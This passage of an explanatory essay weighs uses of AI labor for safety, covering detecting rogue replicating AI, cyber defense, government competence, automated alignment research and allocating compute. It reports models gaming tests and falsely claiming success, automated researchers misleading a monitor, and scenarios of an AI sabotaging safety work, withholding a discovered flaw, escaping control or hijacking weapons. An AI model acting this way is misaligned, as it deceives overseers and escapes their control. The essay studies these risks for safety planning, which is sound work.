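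OpenAI could then contain them. Chan and colleagues worry that more capable systems might keep running outside their operators' infrastructure and form persistent networks. An investigator who found one copy would have to find all the others, because any remaining copy could replicate. AI could help by comparing records from many companies, but each company would need to share its data and act on any warnings. Cloud providers would have to shut down rented computers, and banks would have to freeze accounts.

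It may be hard to tell that an AI is responsible for an attack. Investigators often identify hackers by the tools they reuse, the hours they work, or how they name their files. Murphy and Stone expect AI to remove many of these clues, since it can write new tools and work around the clock. They focus mainly on criminals who use AI, but a rogue system's attacks would look much the same. The difference matters for the response, because police can arrest a criminal, and the threat of prison deters others.

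AI monitors can watch far more activity than people can, but they produce more false alarms. If a cloud provider monitored 10 million accounts and wrongly flagged one in 10,000 each day, its staff would have 1,000 innocent customers to investigate. The provider could reduce this number by focusing on accounts that use enough specialized chips to run an advanced AI. There are far fewer of those, and their owners can more easily afford good security. Monitoring for rogue AI may therefore be possible before every trailing-edge organization has caught up. It would be less effective if efficient models could do serious damage from ordinary computers.

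Carlsmith also notes that well-behaved AI systems competing in the economy would leave a rogue system with fewer easy ways to gain money and influence. He doubts that safety efforts should focus on this, and it would presumably happen anyway as businesses adopted AI.

### Whether defense could replace restraint

Defense appeals to people who distrust global controls on AI, including Buterin, whose d/acc philosophy favors defensive technology. If the world were hard enough to attack, perhaps nobody would have to stop building more capable AI.

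For this to work, defenses would have to be in place before AI systems could carry out the attacks, and keep up as the systems improved. The record so far is not encouraging, because AI has made flaws much easier to find within a year or two, while hospitals still take more than a year to install a patch. Suppose that hardening the world raises a developer's safety limit from 120 to 130 on the toy model's invented scale. If the developer gains 20 points a year, it will use up the improvement in six months.

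A slowdown would give organizations time to install the defenses AI has already produced. Better defenses would make a slowdown less urgent and reduce the damage if it failed. Carlsmith considers restraint extremely important even if AI can do alignment research, because people will need as much time as they can get if the problem is hard. The same argument applies to defense, which depends on slow institutions even more than alignment research does.

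Hardening also does little about an AI system that people have deliberately given access. Companies already give AI agents access to their code, email and accounts, and a handoff would give AI systems far more power. A misaligned system in that position wouldn't have to attack anything. It could also gain influence legally, by earning money or giving good advice until people stopped checking it.

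Another gap is protection against the people who control the most capable AI. For example, a small country that relied on a powerful state's AI for its defense would have little protection against that state.

Defensive AI can become dangerous, since a system that repairs the world's software needs permission to change it. If the system were misaligned, it could add a hidden flaw to a program that millions of people use. Maintainers can review its patches, but they are already short of time. Formal proofs would help, since people could check them without trusting the AI.

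These defenses are least certain to work against superintelligence. A correct proof that a program never leaks a password holds however intelligent the attacker is, but a superintelligence could look for a flaw in the chip that runs the program, deceive the administrator, or use a method nobody has thought of. Nobody knows how many routes to taking control there are, but if there were ten separate ones and defenders were 95% sure of having closed each, the chance that all ten were closed would be only about 60%.

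Carlsmith makes the more modest claim that better countermeasures could extend the "sweet spot" before AI systems are able to disempower humanity. Defenders can partly check this by having current models attack their systems, but they can't test against a superintelligence until one exists.

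## Using AI to make institutions more competent

Defending against an attack can depend on a regulator ordering a software fix, a health ministry buying a vaccine, and a court deciding whether the regulator's order was lawful. If AI made these institutions faster and better at their ordinary work, they might handle the arrival of advanced AI better in many ways, including some that nobody has planned for.

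In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob (2025) makes this case about the US federal government. She expects AI to cause problems so technical and sudden that normal government competence may not be enough. She also worries that regulators will lose power relative to companies. If companies use advanced AI in their business and lobbying while regulators do not, officials will understand less and less of what they supervise.

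### From an incident report to an order

Suppose an AI company tells a regulator that one of its agents escaped from a test environment through a flaw in software that other companies also use. The regulator has to decide whether to order every company to stop using the software. The times in the table are invented.

| Step | Days without AI | Days with AI | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
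| Read the report and judge its urgency | 4 | 1 | An official confirms the ranking |
| Reconstruct the escape from the company's records | 20 | 2 | The company has to hand over the records |
| Wait for the company's formal reply | 14 | 14 | The company has a legal right to respond |
| Assess the risk and find other exposed companies | 10 | 2 | Experts check the conclusions |
| Draft the order and its legal justification | 12 | 3 | Lawyers review the draft |
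| Consult the other companies and the public | 30 | 30 | The law sets a minimum period |
| Decide | 10 | 10 | Senior officials have to agree |
| Total | 100 | 62 | |

AI cuts the analysis and drafting from 46 days to 8, but the order still takes 62 days because the other steps account for 54. Now suppose the law lets the regulator act first in an emergency and consult afterwards, and senior officials have agreed in advance on when to act, so that the decision takes one day. The process then takes 61 days without AI and 23 with it. AI saves 38 days either way, but that is a much larger share of the shorter process.

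If AI progress were ten times as fast as it is today, as in the intelligence explosion that Chan and colleagues consider possible, 62 days would see about 20 months of progress at today's pace, and 23 days about eight months. Even 23 days is far too slow to stop an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which was over in three days, but a faster regulator could still help prevent the next one.

The slow steps have a purpose. The company may show that the regulator has misread its records, and the consultation may reveal that a hospital depends on the software. AI could even slow some steps down, for instance if companies used it to write hundreds of pages of objections that the regulator had to answer.

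If a company challenges the order, AI could help the court search the evidence and earlier cases, but the judge still has to hear both sides. Careless use of AI can create more work. In 2025 two US federal judges withdrew rulings that contained serious errors, and later told Senator Chuck Grassley that their staff had used AI to prepare them.

### What government trials have measured

The strongest evidence comes from the Central Bank of Ireland, which also regulates financial companies. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 143 of the bank's staff. Participants chose either to answer questions about insurers' financial reports or to analyze a large insurance dataset. The researchers gave a random part of each group a tool that used GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

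People with AI finished the document task in 33 minutes on average, compared with 50 for people without it. Graders who did not know who had used AI scored the AI users' answers 17% higher. AI users did well when the answer was in one section of a report, but less well when they had to collect it from the whole document. On the data task, AI users scored 32.3 out of 40, compared with 36.5 for people without AI, and were no faster.

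In the regulator example, reconstructing the escape gives the largest saving, but it resembles data analysis, the work on which AI helped least in this trial. Models have improved a lot since 2024, so that result may be out of date. It still shows why a regulator should test a tool on past cases with known answers before using it on new cases.

The larger British trials relied mainly on users' accounts of their own work. According to ITPro's *Civil servants started using Microsoft Copilot to speed up admin tasks*, more than 20,000 civil servants saved an average of 26 minutes a day, about 6% of a working day, over three months. The UK government's official report, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, notes limitations with complex, nuanced or data-heavy work.

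The Department for Work and Pensions gave Copilot to 3,549 staff and compared survey answers from 1,716 users and 2,535 other employees. Markson (2026), in *Copilot trial*, reports an average saving of 19 minutes a day, but the trial left out frontline staff such as those in job centers. In a separate trial, more than 1,000 software developers reported saving nearly an hour a day with coding assistants, according to Government Transformation's *Government coders save 28 days a year with AI tools*. Civil Service World's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official* notes that the official report on that trial acknowledged that optimism may have led people to overestimate the savings.

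Saving time on a task doesn't necessarily mean that a department gets more done. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) covers a trial of 1,000 licenses, in which 32% of participants returned a diary of their use. Most were satisfied, and they saved a little time on most tasks. But the department found no evidence that these savings made the department more productive, and colleagues without Copilot noticed no improvement. Users also reported that Copilot sometimes made things up.

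The department also observed six people working with Copilot and five without. According to Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*, spreadsheet analysis was slower and less accurate with Copilot, although the diaries had suggested it might save time. The sample is too small to prove much, but the result is a reason to distrust the diaries.

All of these trials tested assistants for individual employees. None measured whether a regulator reached a sound decision sooner, which is what matters most for the transition to advanced AI.

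### Why governments lag

Vaintrob attributes governments' slow adoption of AI to old computer systems, scattered data, a shortage of technical staff, complicated purchasing rules and burdensome legal requirements. Incentives also discourage adoption, because an official who tries a new tool may get the blame if it fails but little reward if it works. She notes that private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI.

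She expects the gap to widen. Suppose a government always uses models that are two years old. If the best models gain 10 points a year on the toy model's invented scale, the government is 20 points behind. If progress doubles to 20 points a year, it falls 40 points behind, even though its delay is still two years.

The US government has since adopted AI more widely. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies in 2025, five times as many as in 2023. But among the uses whose stage agencies reported, nearly 60% were in the pilot stage or earlier, and 11 small agencies accounted for only 2% of all uses. A small agency with an important role in AI policy could therefore be among the least prepared.

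Even high-stakes uses often lack proper documentation. The government requires agencies to describe their tests, monitoring and appeals for any AI system whose output is the principal basis for an important decision. Brookings found that some of the required information was missing for more than 85% of such systems already in use. Outsiders cannot tell whether the agencies took precautions without reporting them.

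Britain has also moved slowly. In March 2025 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found "little evidence of successful adoption at scale", according to The Stack. The committee's chair, Clifton-Brown, complained in early 2026 that the government's plan still lacked detail on how and when AI would deliver the expected gains. By May, the responsible department had pushed back most of its deadlines for carrying out the committee's recommendations until autumn 2026 or later, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026).

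Many public employees have started using AI on their own initiative. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy et al., 2026) surveyed 3,362 of them in March 2025. In the European Union, 65% of respondents used generative AI at work, but only 19% said their organization had adopted AI. Respondents came from an online platform, so the sample probably overstates use. Across all regions, 79% of users said AI made them more productive, and the most common uses were writing emails and editing documents. More than half of all respondents wanted more guidance.

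This kind of adoption avoids the purchasing rules, but it cannot change how an institution works. An employee can use a chatbot to draft letters faster, but only the agency can connect AI to its case files, change who approves an order, or test whether the system is reliable.

### Preparing for an emergency

Vaintrob worries that governments will adopt AI slowly and then rush. After a crisis, an agency might buy a powerful system from one of a few suppliers and skip the testing. So she wants governments to adopt AI steadily now, starting with low-risk uses. She acknowledges that this could make officials complacent, increase investment in AI or alarm other countries.

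Chan and colleagues argue that an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so governments should prepare their responses in advance and activate them as evidence arrives. They recommend integrating AI safely into policy work and writing emergency plans for mass unemployment, international instability and loss of control over AI. They also suggest working out with data-center operators how to pause particular AI research workloads. In the regulator example, a plan prepared in advance shortens the decision from ten days to one.

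Vaintrob also proposes having outside AI experts ready to join the government at short notice, and tools it could deploy quickly. But officials would still have to approve, buy and learn to use the tools during the crisis, steps that already slow governments down. Outside preparation would help much more if the government had already signed the contracts, completed the experts' security checks and rehearsed the plan.

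A plan for responding to a loss of control over AI has to work without the AI system under suspicion. If a regulator used one company's model to read incident reports and that model misbehaved, people would have to read the reports themselves or switch to an independent system. Vaintrob recommends backup systems and qualified staff who can step in. The staff can do so only if they still know how to do the work.

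### What people could lose by delegating

Carlsmith uses "harmful delegation" to describe a danger that exists even when AI systems behave broadly as people intend. People may come to depend on the systems and understand less of what is going on, which makes it harder for them to stay in control later.

One experiment suggests that how people use AI affects how well they retain what they learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI. The students then took tests without AI, immediately and a week later. Those who had used AI scored higher on the first test and kept a smaller advantage on the second. The gains lasted for students who used AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them. The experiment tested how people learn something new,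 not whether they lose existing skills.

Some evidence suggests that doctors can lose skill after they start using AI. At four Polish clinics that introduced AI for colonoscopies, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before the change and in 22.4% of those they did without AI afterwards, according to a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or heavier workloads may explain part of the drop.

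The evidence on public officials is mostly opinion. The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation findings* quotes a trial participant who feared that Copilot could leave staff without deep knowledge of their topics. The Irish trial gives some reason to take this fear seriously, because AI helped most among staff who had scored in the lower half on an earlier test. Managers might see good reports from these staff and assume that the staff understood the subject.

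An agency could keep its staff's skills from fading by having them handle a random tenth of cases without AI. If a case takes 10 hours by hand and 2 with AI, the average time per case rises from 2 hours to 2.8, so the agency keeps most of the time savings. It can also compare the two groups of cases to see whether the AI makes mistakes and whether the staff are getting worse.

Practice would not prevent every harm from delegation. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that as AI replaces officials, nobody may be left to refuse or delay unlawful orders. A government could then become both more efficient and more dangerous. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring government AI to follow the law, and giving courts, legislatures and citizens AI tools to check the executive.

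### Whether competence should be a priority

Carlsmith thinks general competence is too diffuse a target for safety work. Faster pension payments, for example, help pensioners but do almost nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

The opposing argument is that most other safety uses of AI depend on institutions. Suppose AI-run tests detect 80% of dangerous models, and officials act on 20% of the warnings. Officials would then act on 16% of dangerous models. Perfect tests would raise this to 20%, but acting on 40% of the warnings would raise it to 32%. If officials responded more often, they might also make better use of forecasts, inspections and security alerts.

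But it is unclear whether AI can produce that improvement. Officials may ignore a warning because they lack the time or skill to assess it, or because acting would upset a powerful company. AI labor can help much more with the first problem than with the second.

Reviews of past incidents could show why institutions failed. If officials usually had the legal power and the will to act but were overwhelmed, the case for investing in competence would be stronger. If they usually understood the danger and chose not to act, Carlsmith's doubt would look right. A trial could also randomly assign real cases to teams with and without AI, then compare how soon they reached a final decision and how often courts overturned it. If the AI teams wrote faster but did no better on either measure, that would support his view.

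According to Brookings, US agencies begin budgeting a year and a half before the fiscal year starts, while AI 2040 projects that the takeoff in a race would last about one year. An agency that waited until the takeoff began to budget for new systems would probably get them too late through the normal process.

The trials so far give little reason to expect that AI office assistants for a whole civil service would make the transition much safer. The case is stronger for concentrating on a few agencies. Vaintrob's list includes those that test AI models, protect critical infrastructure and enforce export controls. An AI system that helped one of these agencies trace an escaped AI agent would contribute directly to risk evaluation, so Carlsmith's objection would hardly apply.

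## Whether these uses need less capability or trust than alignment research

An AI system that helped a government agency trace an escaped agent would need to be good at reading computer records, but it would not need to know how to align a superintelligence. It might therefore be useful earlier than an automated alignment researcher. The agency would have to give it access to a great many records, though, so it might still be able to do serious harm.

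For any use of AI labor, how capable the AI must be and how far people must trust it are separate questions. People may distrust an AI because it could be working against them or because it could make mistakes they would not notice.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* treats trust as a spectrum. At one end, people assume the AI is actively working against them and build safeguards that would stop it anyway. At the other, they rely on it for everything and could not stop it if it turned against them. In between, they can defer to it on some tasks and keep control of the rest. Full deference, as in a handoff, requires an AI that has good judgment, even on questions where nobody ever learns the right answer, and that keeps accepting human correction. Testing models or repairing software requires much less, as long as people still make the important decisions.

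### The sweet spot and the zone beyond it

Carlsmith's "sweet spot" runs from the level of capability at which AI can radically improve safety to the level at which it could disempower humanity.

Suppose the sweet spot runs from 130 to 150 on the toy model's invented scale. If the best model gains 20 points a year, developers spend one year in the sweet spot. If progress becomes ten times as fast, they spend about five weeks.

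Carlsmith thinks that a developer who can pause only briefly may do best to pause in this range. Like Larsen and Greenblatt, he wants AI to be capable enough to help during the pause. Waiting longer would mean working with systems that could already take over. But he does not find this argument decisive, because practice with an early pause could make later pauses easier.

He calls the region beyond the upper edge the "spicy zone". AI systems there could disempower humanity, and people depend on them choosing not to. AI labor can still help with safety, but only if developers have learned enough about shaping the systems' motives. Within the zone, the danger is greater if a single AI could take over by many easy routes than if thousands of AI systems would have to conspire to use one difficult route.

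Carlsmith suggests that coordination might need less capable AI than alignment research does. If so, the lower edge for coordination could be at 115 in the example, and people would gain nine months in which AI could help governments negotiate but could not yet do much for alignment.

The upper edge of the sweet spot can also differ, because some uses give an AI dangerous powers. Suppose an AI that runs a country's missiles could disempower humanity at a capability of only 105, but is not much use for the job below 110. This use would have no sweet spot, even though it needs less capability than coordination.

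Some people think that no use has a sweet spot, where an AI is capable enough to help but not to take over. Carlsmith expects that an AI able to escape human control could also do alignment research as well as top human experts, since it would probably have to align its own successors. If he is right, AI will be able to help with alignment research by the time it can escape human control, but perhaps not much earlier.

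### What automated alignment research can do so far

Two studies from summer 2026 give a point of comparison for the other uses. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and asked them to correct ten known faults in small open models, such as deception, giving in to users' mistaken beliefs and obeying disguised harmful requests.

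For each fault, five automated researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score based on three to five benchmarks, and tried again. They were not allowed to copy behavior from a stronger model. An automatic check rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

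The top method for each fault improved the model's score on a benchmark that the automated researchers had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also reduced nearly all the faults in longer conversations, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues then compared the AI with 28 people who averaged two and a half years of work on AI safety. The people spent up to eight hours on each idea and covered seven of the faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favors the AI, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while each winning AI method was the best of roughly 150. But the AI cost about $4 an hour to run, and the people were paid $150. Starting the AI from a human idea did not improve its results.

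In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After training on this data, the model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet 5 prepared the data to raise the model's score on this kind of audit, so a different test might show a larger gap.

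All of these tasks had a score to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI on questions that had no such score. They took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when a model's data has changed in an important way. For each question, an agent based on Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 to spend on AI models, plus a separate computing budget. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agents' work.

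The agents searched the literature, repaired faulty computing setups and ran hundreds of experiments with very little help, but the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with hypotheses much like the authors' own but dropped them after small, weak tests. One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other found that a few signals did not work and concluded that no signal of that type could, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same problems, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats.

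Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach. However, Kirgis and colleagues saw nearly all the same failures when they gave one of the questions to GPT-5.6 Sol, and they plan to test newer models.

Both studies relied mainly on Opus 4.8, so their results probably differ more because of the tasks than because of the model. The model could improve a safety score cheaply and well, but it could not tell which experiments mattered or when the evidence was strong enough.

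### How the uses compare

Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it. They judge what he calls "number-go-up" research by checking whether a measurement has improved, and normal science by checking experiments and proofs. To judge conceptual research, which includes philosophy and predictions about the distant future, they mostly have to think the argument through, and they have a much worse record of reaching agreement. Capabilities research has many numbers to improve, while some alignment research is conceptual.

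The table compares the uses on four properties and splits alignment research into the two types of task the studies tested. The entries are judgments based on how each use works, because nobody has measured most of these properties.

| Use | How easily people can check results | Open-ended judgment needed | What the AI gets access to | Work that must follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research on measurable faults | Fairly easily, with benchmarks and audits | Little | Training code and the model in training | The developer applies the method |
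| Open-ended alignment research | With great difficulty | A great deal | The same, plus influence over future models | The developer applies the method |
| Evaluation | Easily for capability scores, poorly for a finding of "safe" | Little to run tests, a great deal to write a safety case | Unreleased models and internal records | Managers or regulators act on the results |
| Forecasting | Easily for next month's events, hardly at all for catastrophes | Moderate | Confidential records, which it only reads | Managers act on the forecast |
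| Verification | Fairly easily for devices, poorly for a clean inspection | Little for narrow rules, a great deal to certify a model | Rivals' most valuable secrets | Governments agree on terms and install equipment |
| Cyber defense | Easily for a reported flaw, poorly for a claim that none remain | Little | Source code, and sometimes permission to change it | Maintainers approve patches and users install them |
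| Institutional work | Slowly, through appeals and outcomes | Moderate to a great deal | Government files and officials' attention | Officials, courts and the public respond |

Several uses include both easy and hard tasks. People can check a reported problem much more easily than a report that no problem exists, as in AI audits.

### Could people judge the work?

The first of Carlsmith's three main objections to using AI for safety is that people may be unable to judge the AI's work. He worries less about this for forecasting, cybersecurity and devices that monitor computing than for conceptual alignment research.

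He is right about a large part of each of these uses. A maintainer can run the attack that a bug report describes, and a rival government's engineers can try to fool a monitoring device. If the AI has made a mistake, they can correct it and try again.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why alignment researchers cannot rely on this kind of trial and error. They cannot safely test their conclusions on a superintelligence, so they have to use indirect evidence, such as honesty tests on weaker models, and judge how much it reveals about the superintelligence.

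Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that even an honest AI could make serious mistakes here without anyone noticing. Developers train AI systems on human approval, which removes the mistakes people see and leaves those they miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that no human reviewer would think to look for. For example, an AI might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. Current systems make cruder errors as well. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of its attempts.

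Combining the evidence is also difficult because studies can share a flaw. Suppose people think there is a 50% chance that a new model is scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals of its own, and then ten AI-written studies all find no scheming. Assume that a study never finds scheming in a model that isn't scheming, and has a 50% chance of missing it in one that is. If the studies are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten depend on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and makes every study reassuring regardless of the truth, the chance of scheming is still about 9%.

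Bowkis and colleagues point out that forecasters and people who write safety cases have the same difficulty combining related evidence. An AI that judges whether all the evidence justifies a training run, or advises a regulator on whether to stop the run, therefore needs much the same judgment as an alignment researcher. The regulator may also never learn whether the advice was good.

One response is to train AI systems to seek the truth on questions where people can still judge their reasoning, and hope that they do the same on harder ones. In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025), Joshua Clymer proposes using questions on which graders have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policy affects university enrollment. Graders would reward the AI for responding sensibly to evidence and for noticing what it does not know. If developers trained the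 AI only on information from before 2020, they could test whether it makes good forecasts or rediscovers later research.

Clymer accepts that this will fail if the AI is already badly misaligned. One commenter adds that the AI might be able to tell original research from questions with known answers. It could then be careful only when someone could catch its mistakes. Developers could try to hide the difference, but withholding that much knowledge might make the AI a poor researcher.

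People can also keep the hardest judgments for themselves. Redwood Research suggests that if AI systems are reliable at everything except strategy, people could handle strategy until later systems improve. This would work well for verification and cyber defense, where much of the work is engineering. It would help less with open-ended alignment research, because judgment is the main thing the AI lacks there.

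### Would AI systems sabotage the work?

An AI that wanted power might sabotage safety work in particular, because success would get in its way. Carlsmith calls this objection "differential sabotage".

An AI system's plan to escape could affect every use in the table. Such a system would have reason to weaken the monitors that might catch it, understate its successor's risk, or omit an important incident from a regulator's briefing. Carlsmith thinks the concern applies to other safety uses much as it does to alignment research, except that sabotage is harder where people can check the work better.

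Checking what an AI produces does not reveal what it has held back. Suppose it finds 1,000 flaws in a widely used program, reports 999 accurately and keeps the last for its own use. Maintainers could confirm every report without noticing that one was missing. To guard against this, they could ask another company's model to search the same code, or use a mathematical proof to rule out that type of flaw. A government has no comparable proof that an AI adviser has given it the best available advice.

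In the study by Chen and colleagues, AI monitors caught automated researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the AI submitted the same model again in the hope of a luckier score. In eight, it tried to mislead the monitor that reviewed its plans. This is poor evidence about sabotage, because the cheating seemed aimed at a higher score, not a less safe model. Chen and colleagues also warn that their systems were not trying hard to avoid detection. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind. Their agents dropped their most impressive claims when the experiments did not support them.

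Carlsmith offers three replies. The first AI systems capable of top-level research may not scheme. If they do, developers may be able to detect and prevent it. If they can't, they might still get safe work from schemers by checking the results very thoroughly and keeping the systems from doing other harm. Carlsmith finds this last option frightening and would use it only until developers had better systems.

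The first reply is strongest for narrow uses. Scheming requires an AI to understand its situation and plan toward long-term goals. A program that looks for flaws in one file at a time needs little of this, but an AI that advises a government on a treaty needs a detailed understanding of politics and AI development. Redwood Research also expects less capable systems to be less likely to scheme and easier to supervise, so a use that works with a weaker model usually requires less trust too.

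### When a use needs less capability but more trust

The last of Carlsmith's three objections is that an AI with enough skill and access to be useful may also be able to use them to seize power. The risk depends partly on what people allow the AI to do. For example, an AI forecaster can read confidential files on an isolated computer and send out only a single number. If it were misaligned, it could do harm with a false number, but it could not easily escape or take control of anything.

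Security work is more dangerous. Larsen and Greenblatt want AI to build and check the systems that protect model weights, but they call this scary because the same AI might later want to get past those systems. They say any AI doing this work must be either tightly controlled or too weak to plausibly scheme. Repairing the world's software carries a similar risk if the AI can install its own patches.

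Weapons are the clearest example of a use that can need less capability than alignment research but still need a lot of trust. Engineers can test whether a drone flies and hits its target, so an AI could design one without much judgment about open-ended questions. Larsen and Greenblatt suggest that building a robot army might be particularly easy to verify. But an AI that can hijack the army could use it against the people who had it built.

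A simple calculation shows how large the difference could be. Let B be the benefit of using an AI for some task, D the damage if it succeeds in misusing its access, and u the chance that an attempt at misuse succeeds. The use is worthwhile only if the probability *p* that the AI attempts misuse satisfies

*p* < B / (u × D)

Suppose an AI that proposes software patches brings a benefit of 1, a malicious patch would do damage of 100, and reviewers would miss 5% of malicious patches. The work is then worthwhile if *p*, the probability that the AI will turn on people, is below 20%. If AI-run weapons bring a benefit of 10, but misuse would do damage of 10,000 and would succeed half the time, *p* must be below 0.2%. That limit is a hundred times lower, even though the weapons bring ten times the benefit.

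These numbers are invented, and nobody can currently estimate *p* with much confidence. The formula still suggests two ways to use an AI that people do not fully trust. They can limit its access to reduce the damage, or check its work more carefully so that fewer attempts at harm succeed. Neither helps much with an AI that advises a head of government. It can do harm without access to computers or weapons, because its influence comes from the leader listening to it.

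### Which uses could come first

AI systems can already find software flaws, run capability tests and draft documents, and they forecast many short-term events about as well as skilled people. These tasks need less judgment than open-ended alignment research, and people can check most of the results.

Engineering for verification could follow soon. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could build and run experiments but were poor at deciding what to do with them. A government that wants a device to monitor data centers could have people choose the design and have AI systems write and test the software. But certifying a powerful model under a treaty, or writing a convincing safety case for one, may have to wait about as long as open-ended alignment research, because all three require the same judgment.

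Carlsmith's remark about coordination is plausible for drafting agreements and developing monitoring devices, but less so for surveillance and cyber operations, which Larsen and Greenblatt expect to need more capable AI.

AI could also speed up parts of alignment research early. In a comment on Clymer's post, Greenblatt distinguishes accelerating safety research from fully deferring to AI. He thinks that AI systems with no interesting ideas of their own could plausibly make safety work 5 to 10 times as fast if they were cheap and could complete week-long machine learning tasks. Another commenter doubts that such tasks make up enough of the work. If people still had to do 10% of the work at their usual pace, the whole could go at most 10 times as fast, and if they had to do half, at most twice as fast.

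The greater danger is what Carlsmith calls "uneven capability arrival", in which AI becomes good at capabilities research before it has the judgment that much safety work needs. This would be a serious problem if developers could make most of their progress by improving scores rather than through open-ended research, because an intelligence explosion could then begin while AI systems were still poor at judging whether a new model was safe. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of frontier AI development requires open-ended research.

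Even safety research with clear scores could fall behind if each test is slow. Chen and colleagues note that some alignment faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Five automated researchers could test about 150 methods for each fault within 48 hours because each training run took about half an hour. If every test took three days, the same work would take them 90 days.

The uses that AI can help with earliest may still take a long time to protect anyone. Suppose AI can design a reliable data-center monitor two years before it can do open-ended alignment research, but governments need three years to agree on the monitor and install it. A developer can apply an alignment method to its next model within months, so better-aligned models could arrive before the monitors were running. Governments that want the monitors in time would have to start while AI could do only the engineering,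 and make the judgments themselves.

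## Dividing scarce AI labor and compute among the uses

A data-center monitor that takes years to install needs AI labor early, but chips being used to design it can't run alignment experiments or search for software flaws at the same time. The best way to divide AI labor among these uses depends partly on what runs out first.

### What is scarce

A company needs chips both to run its AI systems and to carry out the experiments those systems plan. If a safety team uses nearly all of its chips to run AI researchers, they will mostly wait for results, and if it uses nearly all of them for experiments, it will have too few researchers to plan the next ones. The right mix depends on how much experimentation the work needs. An AI that drafts treaties needs almost no experiments, while one that tests alignment methods may have to train a model for each test. Larsen and Greenblatt expect safety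 research to gain more from extra labor, relative to extra compute, than capabilities research does. If so, a safety team should use a larger share of its chips to run AI systems than a capabilities team should.

AI developers may run short of human reviewers before they run short of chips. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that if automation made AI development 30 times as fast, people might have to spend at least 30 times as many hours on review. A company with 20 full-time reviewers would then need 600 or more. She wants any government-led AI project to set a hard limit on how much its own models can speed up development, so that people can keep up.

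Unlike labor and compute, the same calendar time can serve every use at once, but some uses take longer than others however many chips they get. If hospitals take 16 months to install a software patch, finding the flaw sooner with AI protects patients sooner, but a thousand more AI systems will not shorten the 16 months. A use with a long delay like this may need to start first even if another use is more important.

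### The basic rule

To get the most from a fixed amount of labor, a company should divide it so that the last unit assigned to each use reduces risk by the same amount. If the last unit did more good in evaluation than in defense, the company could reduce risk further by moving some labor from defense to evaluation.

Suppose a company has 100 units of AI labor for alignment research, evaluation and defense. Returns are logarithmic, which means that each doubling of the labor in a use brings the same additional benefit. The company gives alignment research a weight of 6 and the other two a weight of 2 each. If *a*, *e* and *d* are the amounts of labor, the total benefit is

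6 ln(*a*) + 2 ln(*e*) + 2 ln(*d*)

The last unit of alignment research adds about 6/*a*, and the last units of evaluation and defense add about 2/*e* and 2/*d*. These gains are equal when the company assigns 60 units to alignment research and 20 each to evaluation and defense.

Now suppose human reviewers can check only 30 units of alignment research, and unchecked research is worthless. The company should assign 30 units of labor to alignment research and split the other 70 equally between evaluation and defense. Alignment research now gets half as much labor as before, although the company's weights for the three uses haven't changed.

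Another unit of alignment research would add 0.2 if somebody could check it, compared with 0.057 for another unit of evaluation or defense. So the company may want to use some of its AI to help reviewers, for example by rerunning experiments and pointing out weak steps in an argument. If each unit of such help lets people check one more unit of research, the best division is 39 units for research, 9 for helping reviewers, and 26 each for evaluation and defense.

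| Situation | Alignment research | Help for reviewers | Evaluation | Defense | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough reviewers | 60 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 36.5 |
| Too few reviewers, same division | 60 (30 checked) | 0 | 20 | 20 | 32.4 |
| Too few reviewers, labor reassigned | 30 | 0 | 35 | 35 | 34.6 |
| AI helps the reviewers | 39 | 9 | 26 | 26 | 35.0 |

Reassigning the wasted labor recovers a little over half of the loss. Helping the reviewers recovers about another tenth, provided they can trust the help. If the AI that summarizes the research makes the same mistakes as the AI that did it, people will approve more work without really checking it.

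Other uses have bottlenecks too. Maintainers had patched only about 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. If they could handle only 10 units of defense in the example, and reviewers could still check only 30 units of alignment research, evaluation would get the remaining 60. The last unit of evaluation would add just 0.033. The company would probably gain more by paying for more maintainers and reviewers than by running more AI systems.

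### Where the example is too simple

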